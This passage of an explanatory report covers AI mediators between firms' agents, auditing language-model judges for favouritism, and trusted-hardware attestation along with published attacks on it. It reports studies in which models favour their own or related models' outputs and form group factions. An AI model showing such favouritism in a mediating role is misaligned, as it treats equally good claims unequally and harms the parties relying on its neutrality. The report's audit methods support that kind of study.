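To see the effect of the commission, suppose a seller values an item at 70 with probability 30% and at 40 otherwise, while a buyer values it at 100 with probability 45% and at 60 otherwise. Yamaguchi's formulas then give the following average gains from trade in the best equilibrium, counting the commission as part of the gain:

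| Arrangement | Average gain from trade |
|---|---|
| Seller makes the offer | 22.95 |
| Intermediary, buyer pays 5% more than the seller receives | 28.8 |
| Intermediary, buyer pays 30% more than the seller receives | 27.6 |
| Intermediary, buyer pays 35% more than the seller receives | 22.95 |

A seller that values the item at 40 does best by demanding the high price and risking the sale. With a small commission, there is an equilibrium in which the intermediary sometimes proposes the low price, so more sales go through. Once the buyer pays about 32% more than the seller receives, the intermediary always proposes the high price and the improvement disappears.

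An intermediary that took no commission and wanted only to maximise the gains from trade would do better still. This differs from Kydd's result because Yamaguchi's unbiased intermediary cares about how much a deal is worth, whereas Kydd's neutral mediator cares only about avoiding a breakdown. An agent therefore needs to know what an operator is trying to achieve as well as whether it is neutral.

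### Ownership, data and rivals

An operator that owns 10% of firm A has the same incentive to favour A as one that charges 10% of A's payoff. An operator that sells the agent A uses may want that agent to do visibly well so that other firms will buy it. An operator may also introduce bias unintentionally if its model has learned to favour agents like its own.

Bias towards one firm sometimes benefits consumers. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2016) considers an intermediary that steers consumers towards a favoured seller. When sellers and consumers gain from the same changes, the favoured seller has a reason to improve its offer, and consumers can end up better off. When their interests conflict, the favoured seller offers a worse deal. At the loading bay, A and B have opposing interests in the choice between (Wait, Wait) and (Go, Wait), so bias towards A can only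 hurt B.

The operator can profit from the agents' reports even if it follows the recommendation rule exactly. If B reports that an hour's delay would cost it 3, the operator learns roughly how much it could charge B to prevent one. The operator could also sell the information to A or use it in a competing delivery business. *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2024) models a mediator that communicates privately with each side and designs its fees to maximise its own revenue. To prevent the operator from exploiting reports in these ways, it should have to fix its fees before it sees any, and its contract should bar it from using them for anything except the recommendation.

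Competition limits how far an operator can bend the rule. If B's only alternative is the random equilibrium, the operator can replace (Wait, Wait) with (Go, Wait) on about 15% of all mornings before B would do better by leaving. If an honest rival offers B 5.25, any such change leaves B worse off than with the rival. But B will switch only if it can detect the difference, either by watching the bay or from its own results. *Biased Mediation*, a 2024 working paper, finds that parties may knowingly accept a biased mediator if the bias isn't too large, and that such a mediator can then promote peace as effectively as an unbiased one. That finding doesn't apply to an operator that hides its bias.

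Outside scrutiny can catch a mediator cheating and also make it more believable. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that democratic governments are more credible mediators partly because their news media are more likely to expose deception. An AI mediator's operator can create similar pressure by giving an independent auditor its payment records, ownership details, and the full set of draws. The agents should choose the auditor and pay it a fixed fee, because an auditor that depends on the operator for its next contract also has a conflict of interest.

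## Testing a language model for favouritism between agents

An honest operator can still run a biased mediator if a language model makes some of the decisions. Suppose firm A's agent at the loading bay runs on the same model as the mediator, while firm B's agent runs on another company's model. An hour's delay would cost both firms the same, but the mediator's model rates A's message as more urgent. A then goes first more often than it should, though nobody planned it. This is *favouritism*, which means treating equally good cases differently because of which agent or model submitted them.

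No published study appears to have measured whether an AI mediator favours AI agents built on its own model. The closest work on mediation, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), deals with disputes between people and lists model bias as a threat to neutrality. Most of the evidence comes from *LLM judges*, language models that score or compare answers written by other models.

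### Biases that are easy to confuse

| Bias | Whom the mediator's model would favour at the loading bay |
|---|---|
| Self-preference | An agent that runs on the same model |
| Family preference | An agent that runs on another model from the same company |
| Preference leakage | An agent whose model learned from the mediator's model's outputs |
| Preference for AI text | An AI agent over a human dispatcher who writes her own messages |
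| Order effect | Whichever firm's message comes first |
| Length effect | Whichever firm writes more |

Swapping the order of the messages cancels an order effect but not self-preference, which needs a different remedy. Choosing a mediator from a different company than agent A's won't help if A's model learned from the outputs of the mediator's company.

A judge that gives its own answers high scores may simply have written better answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two explanations with human ratings. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and correctness. The nine models then scored the same answers, and the researchers fitted this equation:

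$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \eta_d + \text{error}$$

Here *S* is the human score, δ<sub>j</sub> is how lenient judge *j* is, β<sub>j</sub> is how closely its scores track the human raters' scores, and η<sub>d</sub> adjusts for the quality being scored. γ<sub>j</sub> is the bonus a judge gives its own answers, and λ<sub>F</sub> is the bonus it gives answers from other models in its family.

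GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Controlling for answer length barely changed these estimates. The self-preference was small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, so a bias this size can change which of two closely matched models scores higher.

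### Judging equally good answers

Favouritism matters most when two claims are about equally strong. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on such cases. Each model answered 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers out of 10. Answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equally good. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times. The baseline was how often a model picked a designated answer when neither answer was its own.

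| Judge | Picked its own answer both times | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Better models were not reliably fairer. Firms whose agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have reason to object to it as a mediator, because it was biased against its own answers.

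The result for Llama 3.2 3B shows why a test of neutrality also needs a test of competence. The model almost never picked the same answer in both orders, so it was probably choosing by position. When one answer was clearly better, the model picked it only 51% of the time.

The baseline only measures how often a judge picks a typical rival's answer, so a model whose style appeals to every judge would seem to favour itself even if it had no bias towards its own work. This could explain part of LongCat's 30.7 points. To find out, an auditor would have to check how other judges choose between the same pairs of answers.

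Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy on four models with a strong bias towards themselves. The judge compared the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of scoring each answer separately, and the answer that did better on most of these criteria won. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three models' bias fell by less than 20% on average. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

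### How much is only uncertainty

A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will often pick the wrong one, which is sometimes its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the self-preference in earlier studies arose this way. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two and recorded how often it voted for that answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its mistakes don't depend on who wrote the answer.

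Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. The control also changed which models looked most biased, as the Qwen 2.5 family's results on general instructions show:

| Qwen 2.5 model size (parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over the control (points) |
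|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

When its own answer was worse, the smallest model still voted for it half the time, because it was more or less guessing. The largest model made fewer mistakes, but more of them were in its own favour. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had reported less self-preference in larger models. Roytburg and colleagues added their control to the same data and reached the opposite conclusion.

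A real effect remains after this control, mostly in larger models and on some tasks. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the excess was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19 for Qwen 2.5 72B, though each figure rests on fewer than 60 questions. On mathematics, most models showed no excess. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which earlier work had reported to favour their own news summaries, voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for their own. All of these models are old, and nobody seems to have run the same control on the models a mediator would use today.

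### Relatives, students and human writers

Companies often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the stronger model then favours its "student". They trained each copy of a small model on 30,000 answers from one teacher (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B) and had the teachers judge contests between the students. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gave its student 62% of wins and Gemini gave the same student 38%, the average would be 50% and the score would be 24%, because 62 is 24% higher than 50.

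| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

These scores come from contests between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students. The score was close to zero in contests between GPT-4o's students and Llama's. Leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones, such as writing. That is a bad sign for disputes over quality, where a mediator most needs a language model. Companies rarely disclose their models' training data, so an operator may not know that a firm's agent is a student of the mediator.

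Human writers may be at a disadvantage too. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between products or scientific papers from their descriptions, and mostly favoured those described by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over those described by people. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), detected no extra preference for a model's own descriptions. A panel of judges from several companies could therefore cancel out each member's self-preference and still put the human dispatcher at a disadvantage.

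### From judging text to dealing with agents

A mediator may know who the agents are, how they have behaved and what others think of them. Three studies from autumn 2026 tested how models respond to such information. In all three, the models were participants rather than neutral third parties.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether a model would abandon its own answer when seven peers gave the same wrong one. Twelve open-weight models did so 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels. The rate rose to 17.4% when the model was told that the peers were AI assistants like itself rather than humans. With peers from the model's own family, it was 16.4%, which is not a statistically significant rise over the unlabelled rate, but with peers labelled as GPT models it fell to 6.9%. Asking models to reason before answering removed most of these differences.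 If several models serve as a panel, the operator should still collect each one's decision before it sees the others'.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put nine to 25 agents from up to five model families into games where they had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. Nothing in the games rewarded supporting an agent from the same family. The agents split into factions along family labels in all 24 experiments where they could see the labels, and in none of the 12 where they couldn't. Labels lowered the average success rate from 96% to 81%. Factions also formed along shuffled labels and even arbitrary colours, so the agents were reacting almost entirely to the labels rather than to the underlying models.

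*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 simulated societies. In most of these, eight agents in two arbitrary groups shared out points for ten rounds. When agents divided ten points between two others and could keep none, a group label alone produced a large bias in 12 of the OpenAI models, typically about 6 points, as in an 8–2 split. When agents could keep points for themselves, the bias fell to about 2 points. A mediator dividing a benefit between two firms keeps nothing, so its position is closer to the first version, where the bias was larger.

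GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly in live play. But when Chen gave them an invented history in which each group favoured its own members, Astra gave its own group 5.6 more points out of ten, Sonnet 5.7 and Opus only 0.8. With a history in which everyone shared equally, the bias was close to zero. A mediator that is fair when it has no record of past cases might copy any favouritism in the cases it is given, including its own past decisions. An auditor should test it with the kind of records it will be given in deployment.

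### Why hiding names does not hide style

Removing names is easy, and it was enough in the group games. It also stops a mediator from reacting to a model's reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which labelling a text as Claude's raised judges' scores and labelling it as Gemini's lowered them, even when the label was false.

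A judge can favour its own kind of writing without knowing who wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges give higher ratings to text with low *perplexity*, meaning text whose next word the judge can easily predict. A model can easily predict its own writing and that of a student model trained to imitate it. Li and colleagues found that judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, yet still favoured them. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry their teachers' style.

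Rewriting the text helps only partly. When Li and colleagues had another model neutralise the style of the answers, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for one pair of teachers, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for another. In a separate test on answers that humans had already compared, paraphrasing did not reduce the bias. *Style, Not Self* (2026) also notes that paraphrased text takes on the style of the paraphraser. If the mediator's own model does the rewriting, it may leave messages from related models almost unchanged and garble the rest.

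A form with fixed fields hides each agent's writing style from whatever makes the final decision. But the model that fills in the form still reads the original message, so the auditor needs to test that step too.

### A test procedure

An auditor can combine the controls from these studies as follows:

1. Write the facts of each case so that both parties have equally strong claims. A person or a fixed formula should confirm this, because a model may share the bias under test.
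2. Have each model that will use the mediator write up both sides of every case. If model X argues for A and model Y for B, run another version with the roles reversed, so that any remaining difference between the two claims cancels out.
3. Present every pair of reports in both orders.
4. Repeat the test with no names, true names, swapped names and invented names.
5. Repeat it with both reports rewritten in a plain style by a person or an unrelated model, after checking that the facts have survived.
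6. Add versions written by people, and versions padded to different lengths.
7. Give the same cases to judges from several model families.
8. Mix in cases where one claim is clearly stronger, to check that the mediator isn't guessing.

Using judges built on several models separates a mediator's preference for its own model's agents from a preference that all the judges share. Suppose a mediator built on model X decides for X's agents in 58% of equal cases, and judges built on models Y and Z do so in 56%. Only 2 of the 8 points above an even split are specific to X. Replacing the mediator's model would remove those 2 points, but X's agents would keep the other 6 because of how they write.

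The judges need to come from different companies. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), misleading appeals to authority reduced the accuracy of one Qwen model's judgments to 66.5%, and having a second model from the same family check them raised it only to 74.0%. A checker from another family did better on three of the four biases tested, but no single checker was best for all of them. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests for bias between countries, is a good template for an audit. It repeats each question with the countries swapped and uses a judge from a company whose models are not under test. A second judge from another family rescores every pair, and two people score 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores.

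Asking a model whether it is fair cannot replace testing how it behaves. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, but when they had to choose between the two, they generally picked the algorithm, even though it had the worse record.

### How many cases to run

If the claims are equal and the mediator is fair, X's agents should win about half the cases. Suppose the auditor wants a fair mediator to fail the test only 5% of the time, and a mediator that gives X's agents 55% to be caught 80% of the time. The number of cases needed is

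$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.842\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.55-0.5}\right)^2\approx 783$$

The number grows quickly as the bias gets smaller:

| True share won by X's agents | Equal cases needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | 4,904 |
| 51% | 19,620 |

If the mediator picks A 55% of the time on mornings when one firm goes first at the loading bay, A averages 4.75 on those mornings and B averages 4.25. The firms can decide whether a gap of 0.5 is worth testing for.

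These figures count independent cases. The same case in two orders is still one case, and if the mediator changes its decision when the order changes, that case says nothing about whom it favours. If 40% of cases flip in this way, the auditor needs about 1,305 to end up with 783 useful ones. Cases built from the same facts also count for less. Yang and colleagues had about 1,300 pairs for a typical model, but all of them came from 100 questions. If results within a question had a correlation of 0.1, those pairs would be worth only about 590 independent ones. (The researchers allowed for this in their error margins.)

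Passing the test does not prove that a mediator is neutral. If X's agents win half of 783 cases, the 95% margin of error is 3.5 percentage points either way. An auditor who makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level should expect a fair mediator to fail one of them by chance, on average, so the auditor should choose the main comparison in advance.

If the mediating model only fills in forms, the auditor can use far fewer cases by comparing the numbers directly. Two other models describe the same delay, and the auditor records the difference between the costs the mediator reads from their messages. If that difference has a standard deviation of 1, about 200 pairs are enough to detect an average gap of 0.2.

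### What to do about a bias

The simplest response to favouritism is to use a mediator from a model family unrelated to any of the agents, but that may be impossible when most agents run on models from a few companies. The operator can also correct for a bias it has measured. Li and colleagues used a separate set of examples to adjust a judge's decisions. This cut the gap between how often the judge wrongly chose its student's answer and how often it wrongly rejected it from 17.8 points to 7.3. Telling the judge about the problem in its prompt had no such effect.

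A correction holds only for the models and kinds of cases on which the operator measured the bias. In the test by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3-0324 was almost neutral, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-strongest bias towards itself of all 20 models. The operator should therefore run the test again whenever the mediator's model changes or agents built on a new model start to use the mediator.

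## Keeping reports secret from the operator with trusted hardware

The operator of an ordinary server can read everything on it, including the reports that agents send to a mediator. A contract can restrict how the operator uses the reports, but the agents can't see whether the operator complies. Ordinary encryption protects a report in transit and on disk, but the mediator has to decrypt the report on the server to use it, where the operator can read it.

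A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is hardware that isolates a running program and its data from everything else on the machine and from the machine's owner. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes it as a way to separate three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

### How the chip keeps the operator out

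A cloud server usually runs several *virtual machines*, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The program that manages them, called the *hypervisor*, can normally read and change the memory of all of them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's server chips prevent this. Intel's equivalent technology is called TDX.

A small, separate processor on the AMD chip creates a new encryption key for each protected virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, so the hypervisor can read only the encrypted version.

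Encryption alone would not stop a malicious hypervisor from copying old encrypted data over new data. At the loading bay, this might replace firm B's report of an urgent load with an old report of a non-urgent one. The chip therefore also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory, and checks the table whenever anything uses that memory. If the hypervisor has tampered with a block, the program inside the virtual machine gets an error.

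### Attestation, step by step

Firm B also needs evidence that the protected program is the announced mediator, and not one that forwards every report to firm A. *Attestation* is a statement signed by the hardware saying which program is running inside it. On AMD's chips, B's agent could check the mediator as follows:

1. The operator publishes the mediator's code. Anyone can use it to compute the expected *measurement*, a short fingerprint of the program.
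2. As the virtual machine starts, the secure processor computes the actual measurement from the contents, address and permissions of each block of memory. Changing one byte, or loading the blocks in a different order, changes the result.
3. B's agent sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. Inside the protected memory, the mediator creates an encryption key pair. It asks the secure processor for an attestation that includes the measurement and a fingerprint of the nonce and the public key.
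5. The secure processor signs the attestation with a key unique to that chip and its firmware version.
6. B's agent checks the signature through a chain of certificates. AMD's root key vouches for a key for that family of chips, which vouches for the individual chip's key.
7. The agent checks the measurement, nonce and firmware version, and that debugging is off.
8. Only then does the agent encrypt its report with the mediator's public key and send it.

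The nonce stops the operator from reusing an old attestation, and including the public key stops the operator from showing B a genuine attestation with the operator's own key.

The measurement covers what the virtual machine loads at startup, such as the operating system's kernel, but not files that the machine reads from disk or downloads later, which would normally include a language model's weights. The measured program must therefore contain fingerprints of the approved weights and prompt, and reject any others. Otherwise, the operator could pass every check and then load a model trained to favour A.

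Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program works properly. If the mediator's code has a flaw that leaks reports, the chip will still attest to that code. A TEE also can't stop a mediator from revealing secrets through its answers. The hypervisor can still see how long the mediator takes, which may hint at what it is doing.

The operator can also switch the mediator off at any time. An operator that owns A could learn A's recommendation, dislike it, and shut the mediator down before B receives its own. If the program makes a new draw after every restart, the operator can repeat this until A gets to go first. The program should therefore keep each morning's draw the same after a restart.

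### Running a language model inside

Large language models need GPUs, which lie outside the main processor's protected memory. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that works with a protected virtual machine on the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested this combination with Intel's TDX. The GPU starts in a protected state, and the GPU and processor encrypt everything they send each other. If a model needs several GPUs, the GPUs also encrypt the traffic between them.

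An agent has to check two attestations, one for the virtual machine and one for the GPU. Intel and NVIDIA offer a joint service that verifies both. Gu, Valdez and colleagues warn that NVIDIA's part of the system is proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect.

Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the chips. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction to the GPU took at least 12 microseconds longer in protected mode, and one step of text generation in their test program needed about 181 instructions. Sending them one at a time made each step take 2.4 times as long as it did without protection. Bundling them reduced the slowdown to 4%. With well-configured software, protected mode reduced the throughput of real models by about 1–3%, compared with 30–40% with standard software. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of technology.

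Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger slowdown on an older GPU. The Mozilla team ran two fairly small models on a cloud server. Throughput was 11.5–21.1% higher without protection. At a fixed rate of requests, protection also increased the average wait for the first piece of a reply by 21.8% for one model and 27.8% for the other. A loading-bay mediator that reads two short messages each morning could easily tolerate this slowdown.

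### Negotiating over a secret

A TEE can also let agents bargain over something that neither would reveal outside it. Suppose a seller has an invention worth $1 million with a buyer's investment, but only $400,000 if the seller develops it alone. The buyer won't pay before seeing the invention, but after seeing it, the buyer can use it without paying. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. The seller therefore shows the buyer nothing, and they miss out on the $600,000 they could have gained together.

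Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose a solution in which AI agents negotiate inside a TEE:

1. The seller gives its agent the invention, and the buyer gives its agent a budget.
2. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent.
3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either refuses, or time runs out, the program deletes everything.

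The name combines "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) with "AI". An ordinary NDA penalizes misuse only after it happens, and only if the seller can prove it. Here, the buyer never has the secret unless it pays.

Let ω be the value of the invention with the buyer's investment, and α₀ the fraction of it that the seller could get alone. The model assumes that the agents split the gain from a deal equally, so the seller receives

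$$\alpha_0\omega + \frac{\omega-\alpha_0\omega}{2} = \frac{1+\alpha_0}{2}\,\omega$$

In the example, α₀ is 0.4, so the seller gets 70% of the value, or $700,000. The buyer keeps $300,000.

Showing the whole invention has an advantage over proving selected facts about it, because the buyer may not know which facts to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who unknowingly buys an elephant after receiving proof that it can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol.

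A budget limits how much the buyer can lose if the agents make mistakes. If the seller's share is 60%, the buyer can expect to break even when its agent's payments are off by up to 60% of the highest value an invention could have. Without a budget, the limit is 40%. But the seller's agent in this model rejects any underpayment, so random errors in both directions make half of all deals fail. A seller that accepted slightly less than its full share could complete many of these deals.

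### The largest secret worth protecting

A TEE is a poor place for a secret worth more than the cost of stealing it. To raise the cost, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several TEE providers, so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it but *k* − 1 learn nothing.

Suppose that *k* providers collude to steal a secret worth ω and share the proceeds equally. Each one's breach has an independent probability *p* of detection. If anyone is caught, nobody profits and each pays a penalty *C*. The total probability of detection is then

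$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Collusion doesn't pay if each provider's expected gain is no more than its expected penalty:

$$(1-P)\,\frac{\omega}{k} \le P\,C$$

Solving for ω gives the largest secret that is safe:

$$\omega \le \frac{k\,[1-(1-p)^k]}{(1-p)^k}\,C$$

(An inequality earlier in the paper uses *p*<sup>k</sup> as the probability of detection. That would make larger conspiracies harder to detect, and it doesn't lead to the paper's own final formula, which is the one above.)

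The table shows the limit when the penalty is $1 million.

| Providers needed to steal the secret | Limit if *p* = 20% | Limit if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1.13 million | $4,000 |
| 3 | $2.86 million | $9,000 |
| 5 | $10.3 million | $25,000 |

Stephenson and colleagues estimate that cloud providers could protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion if any three of five could reconstruct it. They assume a 0.5% chance of detecting each breach and a penalty of $7.5 billion, which is a provider's share of all future profits from TEE services. They also assume a group is much easier to catch than its members would be separately. Without that last assumption, the limit falls to about $340 million. The researchers call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc.

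These limits are probably too generous for an AI mediator. A language model has to read a whole message, so the providers must combine the pieces of the secret on one machine unless they use much slower methods to compute on separate pieces. If the model runs on one machine, *k* is effectively 1. The limit also applies to the combined value of everything a thief could take at once, so a mediator that holds reports from 10,000 firms has to count all of them together.

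### Committing to forget

Game theory usually assumes that players remember everything they have seen. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study what changes if a player can commit to forgetting. In their model, a player can take a pill that erases chosen memories, and everyone can see that the player has taken it. An AI agent in a TEE could do much the same, because attestation can show others that its program will delete the information.

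This solves the inventor's problem, since a buyer that rejects the invention also forgets it. It could also help when negotiators hold out for a better offer to build a reputation for toughness, because nobody can build a reputation on offers the other side has forgotten.

If a mediator deletes reports each day, its operator can't use them to set the next day's fees. But an auditor can't later check whether the recommendations matched the reports unless the mediator keeps a protected record or produces a cryptographic proof before deleting anything.

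### Whether agents act on an attestation

A secure environment helps only if agents are willing to share secrets in it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to play an inventor's agent replying to a possible investor. They ran each model five times on every combination of ten inventions and four conditions, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

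| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim raised disclosure by 0.142, while a successful check added only 0.023 more on average. The effect of a successful check varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.569 to 0.163, and GPT-5.2's barely changed. A failed check made every model disclose less than the claim alone did.

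The agents weren't in a TEE, and the check returned a result the researchers had chosen. Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of trust, because an agent might hold back in its first reply as a bargaining tactic. Even so, a firm shouldn't leave its language model to decide whether an environment is safe. Ordinary code can check the signature, measurement and nonce exactly, and withhold the report if any of them is wrong. Once the check has passed, the firm can tell its agent what to disclose.

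### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat the newest TEEs from Intel and AMD. The researchers watched the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory, and used repeated patterns in the encryption to recover secret keys. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

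On Intel machines, the researchers recovered a key that let them forge attestations for any program, even though Intel's system rated the machine as fully trusted and up to date. The attack also undermined NVIDIA's GPU protection, which depends on the processor's security. The researchers ran GPU programs without protection and passed NVIDIA's check with an attestation from a different computer. On AMD's chips, they recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

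At the loading bay, an operator with its own server could use a forged attestation to persuade B's agent to send its report to an unprotected program, and every check in the eight-step procedure would still succeed. An operator working alone in its own building might also face a detection probability closer to 0.1% than 20%, which would reduce the largest safe secret under the formula from $250,000 to $1,000.

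Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says that physical attacks of this kind remain outside what its products are designed to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and adds that the company plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change how its current chips encrypt memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, and said that software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

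Schneier objects that physical access is the very threat TEEs are supposed to protect against. Asad and colleagues defend the makers' position, arguing that a TEE protects a customer from a cloud company's software, but the customer must still trust the company not to tamper with the chips. That trust is reasonable for a large cloud company with guarded buildings and many customers to lose, but B has little reason to trust the mediator's operator in the same way if it keeps the server in its own office.

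### Attacks and fixes since then

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips, called Milan, using only software and no physical access. An attacker with full control of the server can extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, and can then forge attestations for any firmware version, so requiring up-to-date firmware doesn't help. An agent can instead reject all Milan chips, since AMD uses a separate certificate for each family of chips.

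Chips newer than Milan have had problems too. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how a malicious hypervisor could corrupt a protected program's data on fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC server processors.

AMD has released fixes for some attacks it considers out of scope. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released updates in December 2025 for an attack that requires physical access. AMD's current firmware also checks for a known type of memory tampering at startup, and the attestation shows whether the check was completed. The latest attestation format lists which fixes are active. An agent benefits only if it reads those fields and rejects machines that lack the fixes, so its checking code needs regular updates too.

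### Who must hold the machine

An attestation identifies the chip and program that are running, but not normally their location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that anyone can download Google's published firmware and run it in a basement. The resulting Intel attestation looks the same as one from a Google data centre.

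An agent therefore needs a second signed statement, from a company that confirms it has custody of the machine. When the post appeared in 2026, the large cloud providers differed in what they offered:

- Microsoft's Azure signed a statement that a protected virtual machine was running in its cloud, but the hardware's measurement covered Microsoft's own software layer instead of the customer's program.
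- Google offered no such signature for its standard protected virtual machines, though work on one was reportedly under way.
- Amazon's Nitro system signed its own attestations but didn't encrypt memory, so it offered no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

Intel published a standard that would let any hosting company sign for the chips it holds, but the tools to use it weren't yet available. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm who controls a machine. Every blockchain network that publicly responded to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or began to, rather than relying on attestation alone.

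A government may also be able to force a cloud provider to cooperate. According to the post, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Chip makers may also keep copies of their chips' root keys, which a government could demand, though the post describes this as speculation.

Using several machines can help detect tampering, but it doesn't protect the reports from theft. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) recommends supporting both Intel and AMD hardware, so that a compromise of one maker's hardware doesn't invalidate attestations from the other's. If a mediator runs on both with the same inputs and random seed, the firms can compare the recommendations and notice if one machine's output has been tampered with. But each machine holds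 a complete copy of the reports, so a thief needs to break into only the weaker one.

For a mediator on a single machine, the choice of who holds it determines how easily the operator can read the reports:

| Where the mediator runs | What the operator needs to read reports | Whom the agents must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | Administrator access | The operator |
| TEE on the operator's own server | Cheap equipment and some skill | The chip makers and the operator |
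| TEE in an independent data centre | Help from the data centre's staff, or a new software attack | The chip makers and the data centre's owner |

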